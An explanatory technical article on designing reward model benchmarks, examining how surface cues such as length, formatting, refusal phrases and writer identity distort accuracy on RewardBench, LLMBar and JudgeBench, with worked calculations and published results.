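# Designing reward model benchmarks that test correctness rather than style

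## What a reward model benchmark measures and how surface cues distort it

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of large language models rely on rewards because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of test items that checks whether the better response gets the higher reward. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response (labelled better) and at least one rejected response (labelled worse).

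### What reward models are for

Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then have people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most recipes also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. One reason for the penalty is that a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part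 II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains.

Best-of-n selection uses the same scores but does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In both uses, the output shifts towards whatever earns a high score, including features unrelated to quality.

A standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. It scores each response separately. An LLM judge is a language model that receives written instructions, the prompt and usually two responses, then writes a verdict, often with reasons. Any capable chat model can serve as a judge, although some developers train models specially for the job. A judge usually needs more computation per comparison, and its verdict can change with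 the order of the two responses. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench that includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers, evidently because its designers expected both to affect the verdict. Judges can replace reward models as a source of preferences, so the same benchmarks often test both. Lambert reports that judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on these benchmarks.

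### From two scores to an accuracy

The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. For a prompt x and two responses with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

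Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 4.5 means little without another response to the same prompt beside it. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded human choices most probable. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r this amounts to minimising the average of the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

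Suppose the prompt asks how many days a leap year has. A reward model gives 2.0 to "366" and 0.5 to "365". The gap is 1.5, so the Bradley-Terry probability that "366" wins is σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to about 1.70.

A benchmark keeps less of this information. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, and scored it by counting wins. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a later benchmark built around subtle errors and style, write the same rule as a formula over a set D of test pairs:

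$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big]$$

The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. Random guessing reaches 50%. Pairwise accuracy measures only ordering, so the leap-year pair counts as one win and still would if the scores were 2.0 and 1.99. This makes it possible to compare reward models whose scores have quite different ranges, but a win doesn't show why the chosen response scored higher.

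### A wrong answer that scores higher because it is longer

To illustrate the problem, Liu and colleagues use three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer states that the cat demonstrates quantum superposition, in which a system can be in several states at once. A publicly available reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave it 4.48. The second answer wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", a link between the states of separate particles, but is otherwise identical. It scored 4.47. The third answer repeats the error and adds a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66.

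In this example, getting the physics right raised the score by 0.01, while adding a phrase that corrects nothing raised it by 0.19. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer beats its one-word corruption with a probability of 0.502, barely better than a coin toss, and loses to the longer wrong answer with a probability of about 0.54. Pairwise accuracy would count the first comparison as a win and the second as a loss, but a margin of 0.01 is poor evidence that the model detected the error at all.

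One example on one model is weak evidence about reward models in general, but larger experiments support the same conclusion. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between reward and length. They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. On a dataset of long-form question answering, simulated annotators preferred the length-only policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with the learned reward model. On a dialogue dataset, the length-only policy did slightly better, at 64% to 63%. The simulated annotators were language models and may have favoured length too, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, if training with a reward model works about as well as training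 with a length target, the reward model has not learned much about content.

Length still distorts the scores of newer reward models, though not always in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model that judged only correctness would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with or without padding, but none of the five did. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was of ordinary length, but often picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several recent models gave padded answers lower scores, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training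 data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

Length is the easiest surface cue to measure, but there are others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. They also found that reward correlated with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation was weak on average, around 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value for individual models.

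### When the cue predicts the label

A surface cue is any feature of a response, such as length, Markdown formatting or tone, that one can detect without checking whether the content is correct. A cue becomes a style confound when it correlates with the benchmark's labels, for example when chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones. A style confound in the test set distorts a reward model's score when the model is biased for or against the same cue.

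The table shows five invented pairs and a rule that always picks the response with more words.

| Pair | Words in chosen response | Words in rejected response | Pick of the word-count rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 140 | chosen | win |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | chosen | win |
| 3 | 320 | 250 | chosen | win |
| 4 | 180 | 175 | chosen | win |
| 5 | 70 | 130 | rejected | loss |

The chosen response is longer in four pairs out of five, so a rule that ignores content and always picks the longer response scores 80%. Its accuracy equals the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer, regardless of the size of the test set.

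Surface cues can distort comparisons between real reward models, which judge partly by content and partly by such cues. Suppose model A recognises the error in 40% of pairs and otherwise picks the longer response, while model B recognises it in 60% and otherwise guesses. Suppose also that errors are equally easy to spot in long and short responses. On a test set where 80% of chosen responses are longer, A scores 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 88% and B scores 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 80%. The benchmark ranks A first, although B recognises more errors. If the chosen response is longer in only half the pairs, A scores 70% and B still scores 80%. If the rejected response is always longer, A scores 40%.

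The confounded set can also underrate a model that is good at recognising errors. A third model might recognise 60% of errors and otherwise pick the shorter response, as some of the newer models in the mathematics experiment may do. It would score 68% on the confounded set, but would match B at 80% on the balanced one.

Results on RM-Bench show that a real reward model's score can collapse as A's does. The benchmark varies length and Markdown separately from correctness, and the model with the best overall average among nearly 40 scored only 46.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) interprets such results the same way. A reward model that uses length or formatting as a confounded feature does well when the cue agrees with correctness and poorly when the cue favors the wrong answer.

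Length is still some evidence of quality, since longer answers are often more informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing length indiscriminately can remove useful content. It also argues that reward models rely on several correlated cues at once, each with some real connection to quality. A correctness benchmark that balances only length may therefore still let a reward model identify the right answer from formatting or tone.

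### Why older preference test sets were not enough

Before RewardBench, developers commonly tested reward models on held-out comparisons from earlier RLHF projects, such as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues or OpenAI's summarisation data. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on these sets at 60 to 70%, because the labellers often disagreed. They base that range on Wang and colleagues, who cite average agreement of 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) quotes similar agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions.

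Wrong labels lower the top score and also shrink the differences between reward models. If 70% of labels are right and the mistakes fall at random, a perfect reward model scores 70%, and one that is truly right on 90% of pairs scores 66%. The real difference of ten points shrinks to four, which can be easy to miss with a small test set.

Reward models can score above the quoted range. In the RewardBench results, some reached 72% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 73% on the summaries. This is partly because agreement between two people understates how well a model can do. If two equally reliable annotators err independently and agree 63% of the time, each is right about 75% of the time, so a perfect model would match about 75% of their labels. Another explanation is that some high scorers had trained on other portions of the same datasets, where a model can learn the annotators' habits along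 with their judgement.

Estimates of how many labels are bad vary. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogues and found that the models' average preference contradicted the human label in about a quarter of the pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the same collection using a different method. Neither estimate was checked against a set of true answers, and for some pairs no true answer exists. In one of Wang's examples, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. An annotator can prefer either, but neither is incorrect.

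### What a better benchmark needs

Lambert and colleagues set a stricter standard, which is that a good reward model should choose the better answer every time when one is verifiably better. That standard makes sense only if the labels are right, so a benchmark of correctness needs pairs of answers that differ in ways someone can check, such as a false fact or a bug in a program. The differences should also be subtle, because an answer that is wrong throughout does not test careful reading. Surface cues should not predict which answer is labeled better. Finally, a reward model with higher accuracy on the benchmark should produce a better policy in training or pick better answers in best-of-n selection.

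The goals of using subtle errors, labeling responses correctly and removing surface cues can conflict. A one-word error tests whether a reward model detects small mistakes, but a human checker can also miss it and approve a wrong label. Shortening two responses to the same length removes length as a cue, but it may also remove the sentence that contained the mistake.

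## Pairing responses that already exist: the original RewardBench

The easiest way to build test pairs is to reuse responses that other projects have collected and graded. Lambert and colleagues built most of RewardBench this way in 2024. They took prompts and responses from existing evaluation sets, paired a better response with a worse one, and checked the pairs by hand unless the datasets' creators had already done so. The benchmark has 2,985 items in four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431).

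Chat uses AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two chatbot evaluations in which a language model judges the answers. Chat Hard adds closer MT-Bench pairs and all of LLMBar, a test set for LLM judges that Zeng, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). Safety combines XSTest and Do-Not-Answer, two collections of sensitive prompts, with prompts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated from human-written examples. Reasoning uses programs from HumanEvalPack and solutions to competition math problems from PRM800K. The last column of the table lists the surface cue that might reveal the label.

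| Section | Source | Items | Chosen response | Rejected response | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B | model strength, length, formatting |
| Chat | AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B | model strength |
| Chat | AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | text-davinci-003 | model strength |
| Chat | MT-Bench Easy, Medium | 68 | graded 9 or 10 | graded 1 to 5 | garbled or repetitive text |
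| Chat Hard | MT-Bench Hard | 37 | graded 7 or 8 | graded 5 or 6 | length, style |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar Natural | 100 | follows the instruction | departs from it | no single cue |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar adversarial | 319 | follows the instruction | polished, but departs from it | polish, on the wrong side |
| Safety | Refusals, Do-Not-Answer, XSTest Should Refuse | 490 | refusal or harmless answer | harmful answer | refusal phrases |
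| Safety | XSTest Should Respond | 250 | helpful answer | refusal | refusal phrases, on the wrong side |
| Reasoning | HumanEvalPack | 984 | working program | buggy program | few |
| Reasoning | PRM800K | 447 | human reference solution | wrong model solution | human or machine style, answer format |

### Strong models against weak models

In AlpacaEval, a model's win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to a reference model's. Lambert and colleagues paired answers from models with very different win rates. In the Easy subset, GPT-4 Turbo (97.7%) wrote every chosen response and Alpaca 7B (26.5%) every rejected one. In the Hard subset, Tülu 2 DPO 70B (95.0%) wrote the chosen responses and OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 (50.0%) the rejected ones. Because the writer's identity predicts the label perfectly within each subset, a reward model could get all 100 Easy pairs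 right by recognising GPT-4 Turbo's style, without any factual knowledge.

The difference in style can be obvious. In one candidate pair for the Easy subset, the prompt was a request for a chocolate chip cookie recipe. GPT-4 Turbo gave an ingredient list, ten numbered steps and some closing tips, while Alpaca wrote one short paragraph. The checkers dropped this pair because both recipes contained errors, but the pairs they kept came from the same two models.

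Lambert and colleagues knew that reward models tend to favour length, and they aimed for chosen responses no longer than the rejected ones. Their main control, AlpacaEval Length, pairs responses from two models with very different win rates (92.7% and 52.6%) but almost the same average response length (1,790 and 1,774 characters). More than ten reward models still scored above 90% on it, so length alone is unlikely to explain their high Chat scores. Model identity could explain them, since one model again wrote all the chosen responses. Similar average lengths also don't guarantee that the chosen response is longer in only half the pairs.

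The MT-Bench pairs weaken the identity cue. GPT-4 had already graded answers from many chatbots on a scale of 1 to 10, and Lambert and colleagues paired answers by grade instead of by model. Of the 20 models that supplied rejected responses for MT-Bench Hard, 15 also supplied chosen ones. However, a small gap in grades often reflects taste. Lambert and colleagues note that the Hard pairs mostly differ in style, such as a short answer against a long one, and that they accepted GPT-4's preference as long as there was some reason for it. These 37 pairs are therefore a weak test of correctness.

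Manual checks removed about 10% of the MT-Bench completions, often for factual errors, but missed some errors. In one published example that passed, the task is to count how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph and sort the results by frequency. "Amazon" appears seven times, but the chosen response gives two and the rejected response gives one. The label is defensible because the chosen response is at least sorted, but a reward model that counts correctly would judge both answers wrong.

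### Polished answers to a slightly different question

Zeng and colleagues wanted pairs in which the wrong answer looks better than the right one. Their largest adversarial subset, Neighbor, starts from an instruction I in a dataset D and finds a similar but clearly different instruction I′:

$$I' = \underset{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

Here sim measures how close two instructions are in meaning, and the threshold ε excludes instructions that ask for nearly the same thing. A relatively weak model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, answers I. The rejected response is an existing answer to I′ from a stronger source, which may be ChatGPT, text-davinci-003 or a person.

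In one pair, the instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with a side length of 4, and the neighbouring instruction is to explain how to calculate the surface area of any cube. The chosen response is just "96". The rejected response gives the formula 6s² in two fluent sentences but never uses the side length. LLaMA-7B had originally answered 144, and Zeng and colleagues corrected it to 96 by hand.

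They built the other three adversarial subsets differently:

- For GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answered it. A question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" gets a good explanation of "bigger fish to fry".
- For GPTOut, GPT-4 answered the original instruction but had orders to be unhelpful in a way that is hard to notice. Most attempts failed, because the answer was either correct or obviously bad.
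- For Manual, Zeng and colleagues wrote the pairs themselves. Asked what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017, the chosen response names the independence referendum. The rejected response is a long paragraph about the region that never mentions the vote.

Zeng and colleagues then filtered out the easy candidates. They had four judges based on ChatGPT compare each pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected or discarded the bad ones. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the final labels, compared with the 63% that Zeng and colleagues cite for MT-Bench.

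With a simple prompt, GPT-4 judged 93.5% of the Natural pairs correctly but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones, averaged over the four subsets. The best prompting method raised adversarial accuracy to 82.8%. Judges based on ChatGPT did worse than chance, partly because the filter had removed the pairs that ChatGPT handled well.

The adversarial pairs also have a style confound, but in the opposite direction. In the cube and Catalonia examples the right answer is the short, plain one, so a reward model biased towards short answers would get both right regardless of the instruction. Zeng and colleagues deliberately used writers of unequal strength for Neighbor, so its pairs don't fit Lambert and colleagues' description of the LLMBar pairs as answers in a similar style on slightly different subjects.

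### Refusals

In the Safety section, the two responses differ most visibly in whether they refuse. For 200 dangerous or offensive prompts, GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and an uncensored version of Mistral 7B wrote the harmful answers. Where no model had refused an XSTest prompt, Lambert and colleagues inserted a stock sentence of apology. Always choosing the refusal would give the right answer on up to 490 of the 740 items, or 66%.

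The 250 Should Respond items work against this rule. Their prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for advice on describing an assassination in a novel, and the refusal is the rejected response. Comparing results across subsets therefore shows whether a reward model simply favors or penalizes refusals. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was right on 80.5% of the XSTest prompts that should be refused but only 41.6% of those that should be answered. UltraRM-13b showed the opposite pattern, scoring 94.8% on the prompts that should be answered and 18.0% on the dangerous prompts.

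### Buggy programs and human mathematics

Length and style are least likely to reveal the correct answer in the code pairs. HumanEvalPack contains a working and a buggy solution to each of 164 problems in six programming languages. The two versions often differ by only one or two tokens, so their length and style are nearly identical. However, all six languages cover the same 164 problems, so the 984 items provide much less independent evidence than 984 different problems would.

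Some of the code results are still odd. An early OpenAssistant reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, scored the working program higher in 0.6% of pairs in one programming language and 100% in another. Programming skill is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Either the pairs contain some cue that varies by language, or the model processes text in certain languages oddly.

The mathematics pairs are much more exposed to stylistic shortcuts. Each pairs a human-written reference solution with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that every chosen solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every rejected solution puts it under an "Answer" heading. A program that only checked for the box would score 100% on these pairs.

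To see whether reward models use this cue, Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged. Accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%, so the format had contributed to the score. The remaining 73% may reflect mathematical judgement, but may also reflect other differences between human and machine writing that the swap left in place. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that people often skip steps that a model would write out. *AceMath* (2024) suggests that the shorter, less detailed human solutions may partly explain why accuracy on these pairs exceeds 95%.

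Very low scores are further evidence of a leak. The DeBERTa model chose the correct mathematics solution in 4.3% of pairs, and Beaver-7B, another early reward model, did so in 8.7%. A model that could not distinguish the solutions would score about 50%, so these two could evidently distinguish them very well but preferred the incorrect ones.

Kim and colleagues rebuilt the task with machine-written correct solutions and nine wrong solutions per problem. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model that had been among the best on RewardBench's mathematics pairs scored lower on the new task than the model that had come last on those pairs. Because Kim and colleagues changed the number of wrong answers as well as the style, the reversal can't be attributed to style alone. They also cite a finding that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong, so some rejected solutions may be correct.

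### How the subsets add up to one score

Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, each item is meant to count equally. In Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues raise the weight of the 447 mathematics pairs until they count as much as the 984 code pairs together. The published total also includes a fifth section, Prior Sets, which is the plain average of accuracies on four older preference test sets. It gets half the weight of the others because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined. For ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the best model in the first results, the total is

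$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

where the first four numbers are its accuracies on Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Without Prior Sets it would be 90.8.

Because sections of different sizes get equal weight, individual items count differently toward the total. One Chat item moves the total by about 0.06 points and one code item by about 0.01, so Chat pairs, which are the most open to style cues, count more than five times as much as code pairs, which are the least open to them. The mathematics pairs make up 11% of the total score. A reward model that always chose the response with the boxed answer in the mathematics pairs and guessed on the code pairs would score 75% on Reasoning.

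The Safety scores appear to use swapped weights for two subsets. Recomputing the scores from the published subset results gives the printed figures only if XSTest Should Refuse has a weight of 250 and Should Respond a weight of 154, the reverse of their sizes. With the correct weights, ArmoRM's Safety score would be 90.5% instead of 92.2%, and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which refuses too readily, would score 71.2% instead of 76.3%. The swapped weights would also raise the score of the rule that always prefers refusals from 66% to 79%.

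### The first results

Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models, and nearly all the leading ones scored much lower on Chat Hard than on Chat. ArmoRM scored 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scored 99.4% and 65.1%, and a reward model based on Mistral 7B scored 97.8% and 50.7%, the latter being chance level. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, had the best Chat Hard score, 80.6%.

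The average for Chat Hard hides an even sharper contrast between its subsets. The table gives accuracies in per cent for three models.

| Model | Chat | MT-Bench Hard | LLMBar Natural | LLMBar Neighbor | LLMBar GPTInst | Chat Hard overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 91.9 | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3 | 67.6 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 70.2 |

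ArmoRM and Starling are tied on Chat, so that section alone doesn't show how much they differ on Neighbor, where the stronger writer produced the wrong answer. Starling is right in fewer than a third of the Neighbor pairs, as one would expect of a model that relies heavily on polish. ArmoRM also loses accuracy but stays well above chance.

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat has the reverse profile. It was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. Its reward for a response depends on how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under a reference model. It does little better than chance on Chat but beats ArmoRM on Neighbor by almost 16 points. A preference for plainer answers would produce this pattern, and so would real skill at following instructions combined with some weakness on ordinary chat. The published accuracies can't separate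 these explanations, because Neighbor changes writing quality and relevance at the same time.

### Objections to the design, and what it does well

RM-Bench (Liu et al.) objects to using a strong model to write the better answer and a weak model to write the worse one. It argues that this saves money but creates two problems. The answers differ in so many respects that the pair can't test sensitivity to a small change in content, and a reward model can score well by recognising the style of powerful models.

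The objection holds for AlpacaEval, where each subset takes its chosen responses from one model and its rejected responses from another. Those 290 pairs are only about 10% of the items but make up 18% of the total score, because Chat is a small section with full weight. The objection does not apply to the code pairs, which differ by one or two tokens, and the Neighbor pairs reverse the usual contrast between strong and weak models.

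Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) raise different objections in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They argue that labels from an LLM judge reflect the judge's preferences even after a person has checked them, and that rejected responses made by altering a good answer or changing the prompt contain artificial errors, unlike the mistakes in a policy's own output that a reward model has to score. The first objection applies to AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and the second to much of LLMBar and to the buggy programs. Frick and colleagues would therefore often object to the pairs that Liu's criticism doesn't cover. They still call RewardBench a crucial first step, although they found that among top models, higher scores on it were correlated with worse results after RLHF.

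Lambert and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits at the outset, warning that answer formats, especially in the reasoning data, might contain spurious correlations and that nobody had yet established how scores relate to later training. Wu and colleagues later showed that the ranking of models is fragile too. They tested seven leading reward models after making 28 kinds of changes to the items that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. The model that ranked first on the original items lost first place under 18 of these changes. Some of the changes were deliberately misleading, such as a comment reading "bad" after every line of a correct program, so not every failure would matter in ordinary use.

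Reuse still has advantages. It gave RewardBench 23 subsets covering chat, instruction following, refusals, six programming languages and mathematics, with little new writing or annotation. Because the accuracies are available by subset, a developer can ignore the mathematics pairs and keep the code pairs, or look only at Neighbor. The checkers also had sensible instructions to drop contradictory pairs, even if that made the set smaller, but never to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since that would have made the benchmark artificially easy.

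The range of difficulty also helps distinguish similar reward models, because accuracies varied more between models on the new subsets than on the older preference sets. Even the easy pairs can reveal gross mistakes in a test setup. When Lambert and colleagues computed the rewards of DPO models with the wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing.

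## Sampling a correct and an incorrect answer from one model

In RewardBench's AlpacaEval subsets, a response's label can be predicted from which model wrote it. A designer can remove that cue by taking both responses from the same model. Even strong models answer hard questions inconsistently, so repeated sampling often yields a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt. Such a same-model pair requires a question whose answer a program can check, but no rewriting or human preference label.

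### The procedure in JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used this method in *JudgeBench* to test LLM judges and a few reward models. They argue that a judge should first check whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both responses pass. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better response than "1+1=2", which is true but ignores the question.

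Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect hard questions with known answers. Tan and colleagues took knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice with up to ten options), reasoning and mathematics problems from LiveBench, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench.
2. Sample k responses to each question from one strong model. They used GPT-4o, and took five responses per question on MMLU-Pro.
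3. Grade every response automatically, discarding any on which two graders disagree, since these usually have a formatting fault.
4. Drop every question on which all the responses are correct or all are incorrect.
5. Pair a correct response with an incorrect one.

One MMLU-Pro question asks which muscle is most active when the lower jaw moves to the right. The answer is the left lateral pterygoid, and the right lateral pterygoid is also among the ten options. Two samples from GPT-4o could explain the anatomy in the same numbered steps and differ only in the side they choose. A judge would have to know the anatomy, or work it out, to choose between them.

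### Why both answers come from one model

Tan and colleagues decided against sampling from several models for three reasons. A weaker model's mistakes may be too easy to spot. Models also have recognisable styles, so a judge could choose by style instead of content. Finally, LLM judges tend to favour their own writing, and this preference is hard to measure or correct when only some pairs contain a response by the judge.

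When one model writes both responses in every pair, a judge can't use the writer's identity to tell which is correct. If GPT-4o wrote both, a judge that likes GPT-4o's formatting, or is GPT-4o, has the same reason to like each one. Other surface cues even out only to the extent that the model writes its correct and incorrect answers alike. Length evens out well in JudgeBench, where correct responses average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561.

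### How many questions survive

Step 4 can discard most of the questions. Suppose the generator answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt. All k responses are correct with probability p^k and all are incorrect with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of getting at least one of each is

$$\text{yield} = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

For p = 0.95 and k = 8, p^k is about 0.663 and (1 − p)^k is negligible, so the yield is about 34%. The table gives the yield for other values.

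| Chance of a correct answer (p) | 5 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 94% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.80 | 67% | 83% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 23% | 34% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 8% | 28% |

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.99, it takes 69 samples to have an even chance of seeing at least one mistake. A stronger generator therefore needs harder questions or many more samples.

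Real yields are lower than the generator's average accuracy suggests, because p varies between questions. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the other half has an average accuracy of 50% but a yield of zero. On 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o gave both correct and incorrect answers to 347, or 25%. Tan and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a generator, and it gave both kinds of answer to only 233, or 17%.

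The formula also shows how guesses get into the benchmark. A model that picks at random among ten options has p = 0.1, and with five samples it produces a usable pair 41% of the time. The program marks one guess as correct, though its reasoning may be no better than the other's. A judge that knows the answer can still get such a pair right, but one that looks for the sounder reasoning has little basis for choosing.

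### What JudgeBench contains and how models first scored

The main set has 350 pairs from GPT-4o: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Tan and colleagues kept 11 knowledge pairs from each of 14 disciplines. To check whether that was enough, they expanded the knowledge set to 770 pairs, and the ranking of six judges did not change.

The table shows some early results, in per cent. The first GPT-4o judge only named the better response, while the other judges had instructions to write their own answer before comparing the two responses.

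| Model | Type | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | judge | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | judge | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | judge | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o1-preview | judge | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | reward model | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
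| InternLM2-20B-Reward | reward model | 62.3 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | reward model | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 |

Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if its two verdicts contradicted each other, so judges' scores are not directly comparable with those of reward models. Both groups scored low for the time. The best reward model reached 64%, while top models scored up to 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs. Tan and colleagues suspect that many reward models had trained on the data behind those older pairs. The boxed answers in RewardBench's mathematics solutions are another likely reason for the gap.

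On coding, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, which is chance level for them. But with only 42 pairs, each pair is worth 2.4 points, and a model that guessed would often score between 40% and 60%.

OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, was well ahead of the ordinary chat models. These results are now out of date, as *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a score of 93.5% on JudgeBench for Kimi-K3.

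### A second set of pairs, written by Claude

Tan and colleagues expected their method to disadvantage the generator. If GPT-4o can't answer a question reliably, it will probably also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. To measure the effect, they repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and obtained 270 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 51 on reasoning, 34 on mathematics and 31 on coding.

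| Judge | Accuracy on GPT-4o's pairs | Accuracy on Claude's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |

Claude scored 19.5 points lower on its own pairs than on GPT-4o's, and fell behind GPT-4o. The mix of subjects explains very little of this drop. Reweighting Claude's per-subject accuracies on GPT-4o's pairs to match the subject mix of its own pairs only lowers its score from 64.3% to 63.8%.

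GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, so Claude's pairs seem to be harder in general. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose Claude's pairs lower any judge's score by d points, and judging its own pairs lowers either model's score by s points. Claude's drop is then d + s = 19.5 and GPT-4o's is d − s = 2.7, so d = 11.1 and s = 8.4. On these assumptions, GPT-4o would have scored about 65% on the main set if it had not been judging its own pairs, about the same as Claude. The estimate is imprecise, because each drop has a standard error of about four points and the effect of judging its own pairs may differ between the two models. Even so, the original gap of almost eight points between them is poor evidence that Claude was the better judge.

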